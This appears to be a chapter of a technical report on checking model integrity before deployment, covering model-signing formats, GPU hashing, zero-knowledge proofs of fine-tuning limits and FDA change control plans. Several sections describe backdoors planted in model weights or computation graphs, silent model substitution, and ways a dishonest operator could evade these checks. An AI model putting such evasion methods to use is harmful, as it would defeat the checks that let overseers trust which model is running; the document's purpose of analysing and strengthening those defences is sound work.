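A server that checks a file's signature before loading it needs a signature format and a tool that produces signatures in that format. For models, the best-developed pair comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source security. Its Model Signing project released version 1.0 of a software library in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard that other tools can implement. Its authors work at Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer. An OMS signature covers the files of a finished model, so it is a way to approve a result rather than a procedure.

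### The manifest and the signature

A published model is usually a folder containing one or more weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. The OMS tool hashes every file and lists each path with its digest in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

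Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two older methods suit models badly. If a publisher signs the whole package as one block, a small change to a configuration file means signing and distributing many gigabytes again. Signing each file separately avoids that, but someone can combine genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature will still verify. A manifest also needs a new signature after any change, but the signature covers only a short list of file digests, and the digests of unchanged files stay the same.

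The signature file has three layers. The innermost layer is a statement that holds the manifest, in a standard format for claims about software. An envelope around the statement adds the signature. The outer layer, called a bundle, adds whatever the verifier needs to check that signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

### Keys, identities and the public log

A signer can use an ordinary private key, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for a later release of the library, also describes support for keys kept in hardware devices. But somebody has to guard a long-lived key and replace it after a theft, which Google thinks the average developer would rather not do. The project therefore recommends Sigstore, a public signing service that ties each signature to a login:

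1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub or an employer's login service. An automated training job can have an identity of its own.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the tool adds proof of the log entry to the bundle.

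The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, monitoring the log also prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. That seems too strong, because an insider who can log in under the company's identity can still obtain a valid signature. The log makes the signature visible, but someone at the company has to watch for entries under its name.

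### One model from signing to loading

Red Hat demonstrates the process on Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model from IBM. An engineer downloads the model's folder, deletes its version-control records and runs the signing command. The tool prompts the engineer to log in, then writes a file called model.sig.

To verify the model, a user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, and the signer's expected email address and login service. The tool checks that the certificate matches that identity, that the log contains the signing event, and that the files match the signed manifest. Verification succeeds the first time. The engineer then deletes the configuration file and runs the tool again, and verification fails with a signature mismatch even though every weight is intact.

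The engineer in this demonstration used a placeholder address, foo@example.com, and did not need IBM's consent. The signature is valid, but it shows only that the holder of that address signed these files. IBM signs Granite models with its own address, through its own login service, so a check for IBM's address would reject the engineer's bundle. The check's reliability therefore depends heavily on where the user gets the expected address.

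IBM's instructions also set the tool to ignore two version-control paths. This is harmless here, but verification cannot detect changes to ignored files. An engineer who could add paths to the ignore list when submitting an update could exclude the file that had changed. A gate should therefore fix the list in advance.

### Adoption in 2026

The clearest case of adoption is NGC, the catalogue through which NVIDIA distributes models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025. Version 1.0 of the library came out a month later, so the earliest signatures were presumably made with a pre-release version. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and uses the certificate to check the signature.

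The instructions fetch all three from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could in principle replace them with a matching set of fakes. A careful operator would download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it, much as a gate holds the approver's public key from the start.

NVIDIA signs each model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication. Google recommends signing during training, and its account of what signing guarantees assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone altered a model after training but before signing, NVIDIA would sign the altered files. The catalogue shows a "signed" badge on a 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. That signature establishes that NVIDIA published the files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released.

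Adoption elsewhere is more tentative. IBM calls its signing feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses. HiddenLayer described Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, as actively adopting the standard. NVIDIA, Google and HiddenLayer led the project, and IBM and Red Hat contributed to it, so these examples are weak evidence of demand from anyone else. They also mostly concern publishers signing models, which does not show that operators refuse to load unsigned ones.

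### From a signature to a permission

A valid OMS signature shows that a model's files came from a particular signer and have not changed since they were signed. It does not determine who may install them, on which server, which version they may replace or what tests they must pass first. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, leaves such decisions to the consumer, who sets and enforces a policy on which identities to trust. If a signer's claim proves false, the consumer can trust that signer less in future.

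A policy that only lists trusted signers gives weak control over which model is deployed. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example accepts any model signed by IBM. An engineer could replace the current model with any other signed Granite model, including an old one with a known flaw, and the check would pass. The certificate's short life doesn't prevent this, because it limits only when the signer can sign, not how long the signature remains valid.

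Compared with the token described earlier, an OMS signature leaves the policy a good deal to supply:

| Part of a token | What an OMS signature provides | What the policy must add |
|---|---|---|
| Current model state | Nothing; its digests describe the new files | The version that the new files may replace |
| Permitted protocol | Nothing | The required tests and who runs them |
| Scope | A list of files | The deployment and component that may change |
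| Counter | Nothing | A number that rises with each approval |
| Expiry | Nothing | A deadline for installation |
| Approver's signature | The identity of whoever signed the files | The identities that may approve this change |

The auditor could create a modification token for a finished model by signing a short file that contains the missing items and the digest of the OMS manifest. The OMS format also has an optional annotations section, which could hold the same items under the publisher's signature. Maruseac and colleagues listed support for custom fields in that section as still to come, and a gate would need its own code to enforce them. Custom fields would not prove how the weights had changed. That would require a separate cryptographic proof about the update.

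The policy also needs a way to block a model, because the verification command only reports success or failure and can't stop a server from loading the files. Red Hat lists one future possibility, which is to use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its admission controllers inspect a program before letting it start. The check would also need to cover models that a program loads after it has started.

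*Wactorz* (2026), a system for running AI agents on small devices, has a more complete version policy. Its main machine stores models by name and version. When it sends an agent to a device, it fixes the exact version and SHA-256 digest of each model the agent needs. The device checks every file and starts the agent only once all have arrived. One pointer marks the version in service, and another marks a version on trial, which receives the same inputs but produces outputs that nobody acts on. The digests ensure that the device runs the version fixed by the main machine, but they do not identify who chose it. To require permission for a change of version, an operator would still need a signature on each change of pointer.

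### How often a gate can afford to check

Gan and Ghodsi argue for verifying models before every use, and cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But hashing on the main processor is slow, which limits how often a gate can repeat the check. It also forces the weights through that processor's memory, whereas newer systems can copy them straight from storage to the graphics processor.

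The Sentry system divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and assigns each block to a separate thread on the graphics processor to hash. It then combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Because PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, scatters a model's layers across memory, Sentry can copy the layers into one continuous stretch, hash each layer separately, or use a lookup table that directs each thread to its block in place. For GPT2-XL, which occupies 8,623 MB, copying requires another 8,623 MB, while the other two methods need 54 MB each.

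Hashing in place was the fastest method in most tests. Hashing by layer was usually the slowest, but its output would suit a token with a narrow scope. If a token permits changes to only four layers, the gate can compare the digests of all the others before and after the update.

The reported 269-fold speedup is for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which make the baseline much faster, so the gain on the same graphics card was at most about 30-fold. On an A100, a data-centre card, it reached 52-fold. Signing the record that contains the digest took only about 9 milliseconds.

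Sentry probably hashed GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second, assuming the 26-second baseline and the 269-fold speedup come from the same test. At those rates, hashing the 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 would take more than six minutes on the main processor and about 1.5 seconds with Sentry. This is a long extrapolation, since GPT2-XL was the largest model tested and the Llama files would not fit on the card used. Even so, hourly checks look practical if they don't slow the server's answers too much.

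Sentry supports only NVIDIA graphics processors, though four different NVIDIA cards produced identical digests. It hashes weight arrays in memory, whereas OMS hashes files, so their digests differ. A publisher who wants users to be able to check both kinds of digest has to sign both.

Modelwrap, a system from the model-hosting company Tinfoil (2026), lets a server start without hashing the whole model first. It stores the weights on a read-only disk with a Merkle tree of their blocks. The operating system holds the trusted root digest and checks each block as it reads it, a method Android phones have used for their system software since 2013. If someone alters a block on disk, the next read of that block fails. Because the check happens at the disk, it would not detect a change to the copy on the graphics processor. This is Tinfoil's own description of its design.

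### Changes outside the weights

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, showed that someone with access to a model file can add hidden behaviour by altering the model's computation graph without changing the weights. A digest of the weights alone therefore still matches. They recommend signing or hashing the entire graph, so that any change to its operations or their order invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of graph digests for trusted releases, and automated checks that rehash deployed graphs and refer any difference to a person.

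OMS meets the first recommendation if the graph is in one of the signed files. In ONNX, a common format for deployed models, the graph is part of the model file, so the file's digest covers it. Sentry's model digest covers only the arrays of weights, so an operator who relied on it would need a separate digest for the graph.

Converting a signed model to a different format creates another gap. If an operator exports the model to ONNX for faster serving, the exported file has a new digest, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. Someone has to sign the exported file, and that person needs reason to believe that the export changed nothing important. Schulz and colleagues call for formal tools that could certify that a model computes the same function before and after export. Until such tools exist, the approver could require the operator to repeat the export in a controlled environment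 and compare the results.

### A valid manifest and a different model

Even a signature over every file identifies only the files. In *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, Coslett (2026) argues that deployment systems authenticate software and credentials without establishing which neural network is producing the answers. In a companion note, *Measured Model Substitution Under Valid Agent Credentials*, Coslett replaced the model behind a live service in three scenarios, and the existing controls relevant to each scenario still passed. Across the three, these included the program's credentials, the customer's access key, the server's health checks and the integrity of the file manifest.

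Coslett then measured the network's internal activity while it processed an input. The measurement detected all three substitutions, and the service's policy software refused the requests. Each check took 5.7 to 6.7 seconds on one A100 with the model already loaded.

The failure of the ordinary controls is easy to believe, because none of them measures the network that is running. The detector needs more evidence, because three trials cannot establish how often it would miss a substitution or reject the right model. Coslett also published the work through Fall Risk AI, a company with patents pending, and not in a journal, so an independent test would be useful.

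An operator who controls the server can close this gap by hashing the weights in memory. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that a customer who reaches the model over the internet can't do this because the provider hides the weights and the routing of requests. The customer can only collect examples of the approved model's behaviour and compare later behaviour with them. *AgentTrace* (2026) considers an adversary who replaces the model and edits the system prompt or sampling settings to disguise the change, while the customer's own software stays unchanged. A behavioural comparison may give the customer good reason to suspect such a replacement, but it is a statistical judgement and cannot confirm that the provider is running weights with a particular digest.

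### The IETF lifecycle draft

Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force would have the provider sign every answer. When the provider deploys a model, it creates a signing key for that deployment and signs a record that binds the key to the digest of the weights. The record also includes a hardware attestation. For each request, the server signs the digests of the input, output and weights together with a nonce, a timestamp and a sequence number. The customer checks this signature and can follow the chain of records back to the training data.

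The draft uses three levels of key. A root key lasts for years and signs the model-family keys, which last for months. Those keys sign the deployment records, and each deployment has an answer-signing key that lasts for days or weeks. If someone steals an answer-signing key, the provider withdraws it and publishes a notice. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtains the root key can forge the whole chain.

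Sharif lists silently replacing a model with a cheaper one among the threats. But the provider holds all these keys, and a dishonest provider could run the cheaper model and sign its answers with the original deployment's key. The hardware attestation would have to prevent this by showing that only the approved software can use the key. The draft's sample record has a field for the attestation, but the steps for checking an answer do not include verifying the attestation.

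Sharif computes the digest from the arrays of weights and describes the architecture with a short label, so altering the computation graph would leave both unchanged. Sentry's digest has the same gap. The sample deployment record also has no field for the system prompt, so the scheme would not have revealed the edits to Grok's prompt.

Sharif marked the document as intended for the standards track, which was the author's aim and not a decision by the Task Force. The draft has now lapsed. It carries the Task Force's usual notice that others should cite such documents only as work in progress.

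## Proving that an update stayed within limits: fine-tuning integrity

A signature on a finished model does not show how the new weights differ from the ones they replace. Anyone who holds both sets can subtract one from the other, but an outside auditor often can't, because the operator keeps the weights secret. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) propose a cryptographic proof of fine-tuning integrity, their term for the property that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base model only in ways that a policy allows. The operator produces the proof, and the auditor checks it without seeing either model.

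The paper's example is a cloud service that adapts a model for a customer under a policy that permits only low-rank updates of rank 4 or less. A dishonest service could make a rank-20 change containing a backdoor, or rewrite entire layers, and still describe the result as a light adaptation. The proof is meant to expose such violations. It could enforce part of the permitted protocol if included in a modification token, but it contains no approver's signature, counter or expiry time, and it doesn't stop anyone from loading a model.

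### Commitments, proofs and three kinds of limit

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The operator computes a short string from the weights and a random number, then publishes the string. The operator can't later pass off different weights as the original ones, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. A plain digest also prevents substitution but hides the weights less well, since anyone with a guess at the weights can hash the guess and compare.

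A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related system for auditing language models, lists this as one of three usual requirements. The others are that an honest prover can always produce a proof the verifier accepts, and that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, which is called soundness. If the proof is also much quicker to check than the original computation, cryptographers call it succinct.

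The proof must show that the change Δ = W* − W₀ lies within the policy, where W₀ is the base weights committed to in C₀ and W* is the new weights committed to in C*. Shang and Chen split the model into blocks, typically single weight matrices, and the policy applies one or more of three limits to each block.

| Limit | What it restricts | Training that fits it | Reported proof size per block |
|---|---|---|---|
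| Norm | The overall size of Δ, at most ε | Training that keeps every weight close to its old value | 20–40 KB |
| Rank | The rank of Δ, at most r | Low-rank adapters | 4–10 KB for r = 8 |
| Sparsity | The number of changed parameters, at most k | Learned prompts, edits to a few neurons | 3–5 KB for k = 100 |

For example, a change matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) changes four parameters. Its rank is 1 because the second row is a multiple of the first. Its Frobenius norm, one measure of its size, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √65, or about 8.1.

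### The low-rank check

The rank check turns a question about matrices into one about polynomials, which a verifier can test at a single random point. All the arithmetic is in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap round at a large prime q.

1. The operator converts each matrix into a polynomial in two variables, with the entry in row i and column j as the coefficient of XⁱYʲ (counting from zero). Call the polynomials P₀ for the old weights and P* for the new.
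2. If Δ has rank at most r, then P* − P₀ equals a sum of r products f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y). The operator commits to P₀, P* and every f and g.
3. The verifier picks a random point (x, y).
4. The operator reveals the value of each polynomial at that point, along with a short proof that the value matches the commitment.
5. The verifier accepts if P*(x, y) − P₀(x, y) equals the sum of the products.

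For the matrix above, P* − P₀ = 2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY, which factors into (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). At x = 5 and y = 10, both sides equal 357. Suppose a dishonest operator changes the last entry from 6 to 7, which raises the rank to 2, but commits to the same two factors. The left side becomes 407 while the right side stays at 357, so the verifier rejects the claim. The two sides differ by XY, so the verifier would accept the false claim only if x or y were zero.

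By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree D equals zero at a random point with probability at most D/q. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, D is 8,190, and q is about 2²⁵⁵ for the commitment scheme that Shang and Chen use, so a false claim passes with probability at most about 2⁻²⁴². This bound requires the operator to commit to the factors before learning the point, because an operator who already knew it could choose factors that agree there and nowhere else.

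The verifier sees 2r + 2 numbers computed from the weights and could use them to test a guess at the weights, so a finished system would have to mask these numbers.

Rounding is a bigger practical difficulty. Operators often merge an adapter into the weights and store the result as 16-bit numbers. The rounding errors vary from entry to entry, so the total change will usually have full rank, and an honest update would fail the rank check. The operator could commit to the exact sum before rounding, but then the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one in service. Keeping the adapter as a separate file avoids the problem, but a gate with access to that file can read the rank from its dimensions and needs no proof.

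The sparsity check works similarly. The operator commits to a list of at most k parameter changes and proves the list's length without revealing which parameters are on it. The verifier then draws random coefficients, and the operator proves that the listed changes, weighted by those coefficients, add up to the whole difference between the two models weighted the same way. An unlisted change escapes one test with probability 1/q, and repeating the test t times lowers that to 1/qᵗ.

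### The norm check and its threshold

For the norm check, each test gives every parameter a random plus or minus sign, and the operator adds up all the changes with those signs. Shang and Chen call the total z a random projection. If Δ is spread over many parameters, z behaves much like a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the Frobenius norm of Δ. The operator commits to each z, then proves that it is correct and lies between −τ and τ. With m projections and an error allowance δ, the threshold is

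τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)).

An honest update, with a norm of at most ε, will rarely produce a total beyond τ. The check is secure only if an update that breaks the limit is also likely to produce a total beyond τ at least once. The published proof does not establish this. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the probability that z exceeds a threshold, but catching a dishonest operator requires a lower bound.

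For example, with m = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε. The check would catch a spread-out change with a norm of 1.5ε only if at least one projection landed more than 2.9 standard deviations from zero, which happens in about 0.34% of projections. The chance of this happening at least once in 40 projections is about 13%, so the check would accept about seven in eight of these changes.

An attacker does even better by concentrating the change in one parameter. If the operator alters a single weight by 4ε, every projection equals 4ε or −4ε, so the check always passes.

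Shang and Chen nevertheless report that the check rejects any drift more than 10% over the limit, with an error probability δ below 2⁻³⁰. With that δ and 40 projections, the formula raises the threshold τ to about 7ε. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in the correct direction, then shows that the check has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching a drift of 1.1ε. Using more projections barely helps, because the threshold rises with their number.

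The paper also lists the random signs among the public parameters, which exist before the operator commits to the new weights. An operator who knows all the signs in advance can construct a huge change for which every total is zero. Deriving the signs from the commitments would prevent this, because nobody would know them earlier.

The threshold also looks repairable. The average of the squared totals estimates the squared norm, so the verifier could limit that average instead of each total. With 40 projections and a limit of 1.5ε², it would catch about 95% of spread-out changes of norm 1.5ε and wrongly reject about 2% of honest updates of norm ε. It would also catch the single altered weight. More projections would improve both rates, though the operator would have to prove a slightly more complicated statement. Until someone makes and tests such a repair, an approver should not rely on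 the norm check. The rank and sparsity checks use different arguments and don't share the error.

### Test results and the cost of proving

Shang and Chen tested a prototype on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 and a small six-layer classifier. The complete proof for the language model is 3.8 MB and took 8.2 minutes to produce on one A100 graphics card, compared with 12 seconds for ResNet-50 and 0.8 seconds for the classifier. These times cover only the cryptography, not the fine-tuning.

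They also tested updates that broke the policy. They report that the rank check caught more than 99.999% of updates above rank 8, and that the sparsity check would miss an extra changed parameter less than once in ten billion attempts. The second figure presumably comes from the theory, since trials alone could hardly confirm it. For instance, 500 trials without a miss would only show that the miss rate is probably below 0.6%. Such trials are more useful for exposing programming mistakes.

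The verification time for the language model is harder to accept. Shang and Chen report 310 milliseconds for thousands of block proofs that each take at least 5 milliseconds to verify. Checking a thousand of them one at a time would take at least five seconds. Their optimisations reduce verification time about 7.8-fold, but that would only bring five seconds down to about 640 milliseconds, so part of the gap is unexplained. They acknowledge that the resources needed for proving remain an obstacle for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

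Shang and Chen put a general-purpose proof for the same language model at more than 1 GB. Groth16, a well-known proof system, can handle any precisely stated relation between two models, and its proofs are only about 200 bytes long, however large the models are. The 1 GB figure therefore can't describe a Groth16 proof, though it might describe the data needed to produce one. Specialised proofs of 3.8 MB are much longer than Groth16 proofs, but they may require less work before verification. With Groth16, the operator has to express the whole comparison as an arithmetic circuit that grows with the number of parameters, and someone has to carry out a separate setup for each circuit.

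### Whether a short proof needs a structured change

Shang and Chen also argue that short proofs are impossible without limits like theirs. Their theorem is that if a policy lets a fixed fraction of a model's n parameters change arbitrarily, a proof that is secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power must have a length proportional to n.

The argument for this uses a known result about communication. Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits, and Alice may send Bob one message. For Bob to tell reliably whether the strings differ in few places or many, the message's length must be proportional to n. If short proofs existed, the argument goes, one could serve as the message.

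However, producing the proof requires both strings, and neither Alice nor Bob has both. The definition behind the theorem also lets the verifier see both sets of weights, so the verifier can count the differences directly. An empty proof therefore meets the definition, and the theorem fails as stated. It might hold if the verifier saw only commitments, but showing that would require a new argument.

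The practical case for limiting an update's norm, rank or sparsity depends little on the theorem. Shang and Chen note that the theorem doesn't apply to proofs that are secure only against opponents with realistic computing power, and Groth16 is one of these. The better argument for such limits is that they may reduce the computation needed for proving.

### The proof as part of a token

Suppose the insurer in the invented example refuses to show the auditor its weights. The auditor can still approve a procedure beforehand. The protocol file now contains the commitment C₀, a rank limit of 8 for the attention matrices (the parts of the network that relate words to one another) and a rule that nothing else may change. The auditor hashes this file and signs the digest as the token's H(P) field.

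The insurer can train the update anywhere, then submits the token, the file, the new commitment C* and the proof. The gate runs its five usual checks and verifies the proof. It also needs the random number used to create C*, so that it can recompute the commitment from the weights it is about to load. Without this step, the insurer could prove a statement about one model and install another. Someone must also confirm that C₀ and the digest H(M) describe the same running model. Shang and Chen assume that the base commitment is correct.

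In the original example, the gate trained the adapter itself. With a proof, it can enforce the rank limit without doing the training, but the proof doesn't show that the insurer used the approved dataset, stopped at 2,000 steps or ran the 1,200 stored cases.

A gate that holds both sets of weights could check the rank limit itself, so the proof is mainly useful to people outside the operator, such as the auditor. They can verify it later without accessing the servers or trusting the gate's report.

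The operator must not control the setup. The commitment scheme behind the rank check starts from a secret number that someone generates and must then destroy. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs, so an insurer that ran the setup alone could get any update past the auditor. Shang and Chen mention schemes that need no such secret, but their proofs are larger and slower to verify.

Shang and Chen allow proofs to form a chain, in which each proof compares a version with the one before it, and a failed proof invalidates everything after it. But the permitted changes add up, so 512 updates of rank 8 could completely replace a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a valid proof at every step. The auditor can prevent this by also requiring a proof against the original base model.

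Shang and Chen recommend choosing the limits by running the intended training several times and measuring the results. They suggest a norm limit of two to three times the size of a legitimate update, and a rank limit equal to the adapter's rank, or twice that if the training method isn't known in advance. This procedure doesn't test whether a harmful update would also fit within the limits.

### Small changes with large effects

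Shang and Chen say that their proofs restrict how the weights change but do not certify how the model behaves. For example, a model that screens insurance claims might compare a score with a cut-off stored as one weight. Changing that weight could make the model approve every claim. The change affects one parameter and has rank 1, so it would pass almost any limit on sparsity or rank that allows that block of weights to change at all.

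Language models seldom have such an obvious switch, but the usual limits allow much larger changes. A rank-8 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrices in each of 32 layers has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, equal to 0.12% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a backdoor that altered only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

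Shang and Chen nevertheless expect the limits to make attacks harder. They cite research suggesting that adding backdoors or removing safety training usually requires larger changes, higher rank or more altered parameters than ordinary fine-tuning. Some experiments support the claim about rank. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026), researchers who trained text classifiers on poisoned examples found that low-rank updates made the resulting backdoors substantially less reliable, with little loss of accuracy on clean text. The benefit faded as the rank increased. However, the attacker in those experiments controlled only the data, while the dishonest service that Shang and Chen want to catch controls the whole training process and can search for the most harmful update that the rank limit permits.

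A sparsity limit, however, could admit an implanted backdoor and reject an ordinary full fine-tune. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted backdoors tend to make large changes to a small number of weight vectors. A norm limit on each block would work better against this kind of attack, but the check for that limit has the faulty threshold.

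Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. An operator can make this comparison directly and see which weights changed and by how much. An auditor who has only a zero-knowledge proof learns that the change stayed within the limits, but cannot check its pattern for anything suspicious. If the operator is willing to show the weights to a trusted inspector, the direct comparison gives better evidence.

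### Proofs about training and test scores

Other proofs can cover parts of the protocol that a rank limit leaves out. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves each step of training a low-rank adapter, including the model's predictions, the calculation of how each number should change, and the update itself. If the operator also commits to the approved dataset, this comes close to showing that the adapter came from the procedure the auditor signed, though it doesn't show that the dataset was clean.

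The likely obstacle is proving time, because every training step adds to it. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, the insurer's 2,000 steps would take nearly three weeks to prove. Adapter training is a different workload, so this is only a rough indication.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only a test result. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as prediction error or how often the model refuses harmful requests. The operator then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the operator can't tune the model to pass them. The operator runs the committed model on those texts and proves the score. With a second commitment, the proof can also show whether the new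 version does better than the old one.

The reported times are for the main operations, measured separately, and not for a complete audit. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving those operations took 41 to 59 seconds, and for a 13-billion-parameter model it took 131 seconds. Verification took less than half a second for texts of 512 word fragments. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers, so the score could differ slightly from the deployed model's.

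An approver could require both a rank proof and a score proof before the gate accepts an update. Both proofs would have to refer to the same committed weights, since otherwise the operator could use a harmless model for the score proof and a different one for the rank proof. A backdoored update could still pass both if it fits within the rank limit and none of the auditor's texts contains the backdoor's trigger.

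## Changes approved in advance: the US rules for medical devices

Regulators can also approve limits on future updates without any cryptography. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses machine learning can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without applying again. The FDA approves a procedure, as the insurer's auditor did in the invented example, but no gate checks that the manufacturer has followed it.

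The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA wanted such plans because US rules assess a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely the same in use. A manufacturer therefore generally has to apply again when it makes an important change, which suits a hip implant better than a model that improves with retraining. The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

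### The statute and the current guidance

Section 515C, as it appears in the U.S. Code, covers two routes to market. A device can be approved on its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, or cleared because it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. On both routes, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell an unsafe or ineffective device on the promise of fixing it later.

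The section also limits the use of updated devices as predicates. If a company seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has changed under a plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed. Otherwise, a series of updates that the FDA never examined could become the standard for other companies' products.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It followed an FDA edition with the same title, issued in December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that both editions include a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance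 on change control plans for medical devices in general.

Both editions divide a plan into three parts, which the 2024 edition describes in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often updates will happen, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same one.
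2. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

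### A patient monitor that sounds too many alarms

One of the six hypothetical examples in the 2024 edition is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan permits this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the model detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

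The example uses letters in place of numbers, so these figures are invented. Suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the retrained model's sensitivity is above 87% after allowing for chance. If the model detects 890 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 87.1%, and the update passes. If it detects 445 of 500, the measured sensitivity is still 89%, but the lower end is about 86.3%, and the update fails. Both calculations treat the original 90% as exact. A plan that gave the margin but not the statistical method would let the manufacturer choose a method that passed both.

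The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original is needed because small losses add up, as small changes do in a chain of low-rank updates. With enough test data, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 2 points could all pass a comparison with the previous version, leaving the device detecting 80% of emergencies instead of 90%.

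If an update misses its pass marks, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update. It may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, which is reasonable when, for example, a data file was corrupted. But the manufacturer carries out the investigation itself, and every repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

### Changes that fall outside the plan

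In a second scenario for the same monitor, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission. (This model did not reduce false alarms either, so it would presumably have failed the planned test as well.)

A gate that hashed only the model could miss this kind of violation. Suppose a retrained model reduced false alarms as planned and could also predict emergencies. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release those weights for detection, but could not label them as able to predict emergencies. To detect a change to the label, the gate would have to hash the label too.

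A change listed in the plan can also fall outside it because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for a particular group of patients. The protocol specifies a reference standard, which is the method for deciding the right answer in each case, but the manufacturer has to use a different one. The FDA therefore requires a new submission.

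The other examples have similar limits. Software that analyses skin lesions may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specification, but may not switch to heat-sensing cameras or become a product for patients to use themselves. Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays may not start detecting collapsed lungs, even if it does so just as accurately.

### Plans in use

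*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found a plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and think there are barriers nobody has yet identified. They counted plans, not the updates released under them, so the figure is little evidence of how well a plan controls changes.

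They also looked for the main parts of each plan, and found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. Since the FDA expects all three before it authorises a plan, the gaps probably reflect what the public documents leave out. Manufacturers may withhold trade secrets from those documents. An outsider might therefore be unable to check an update against its protocol.

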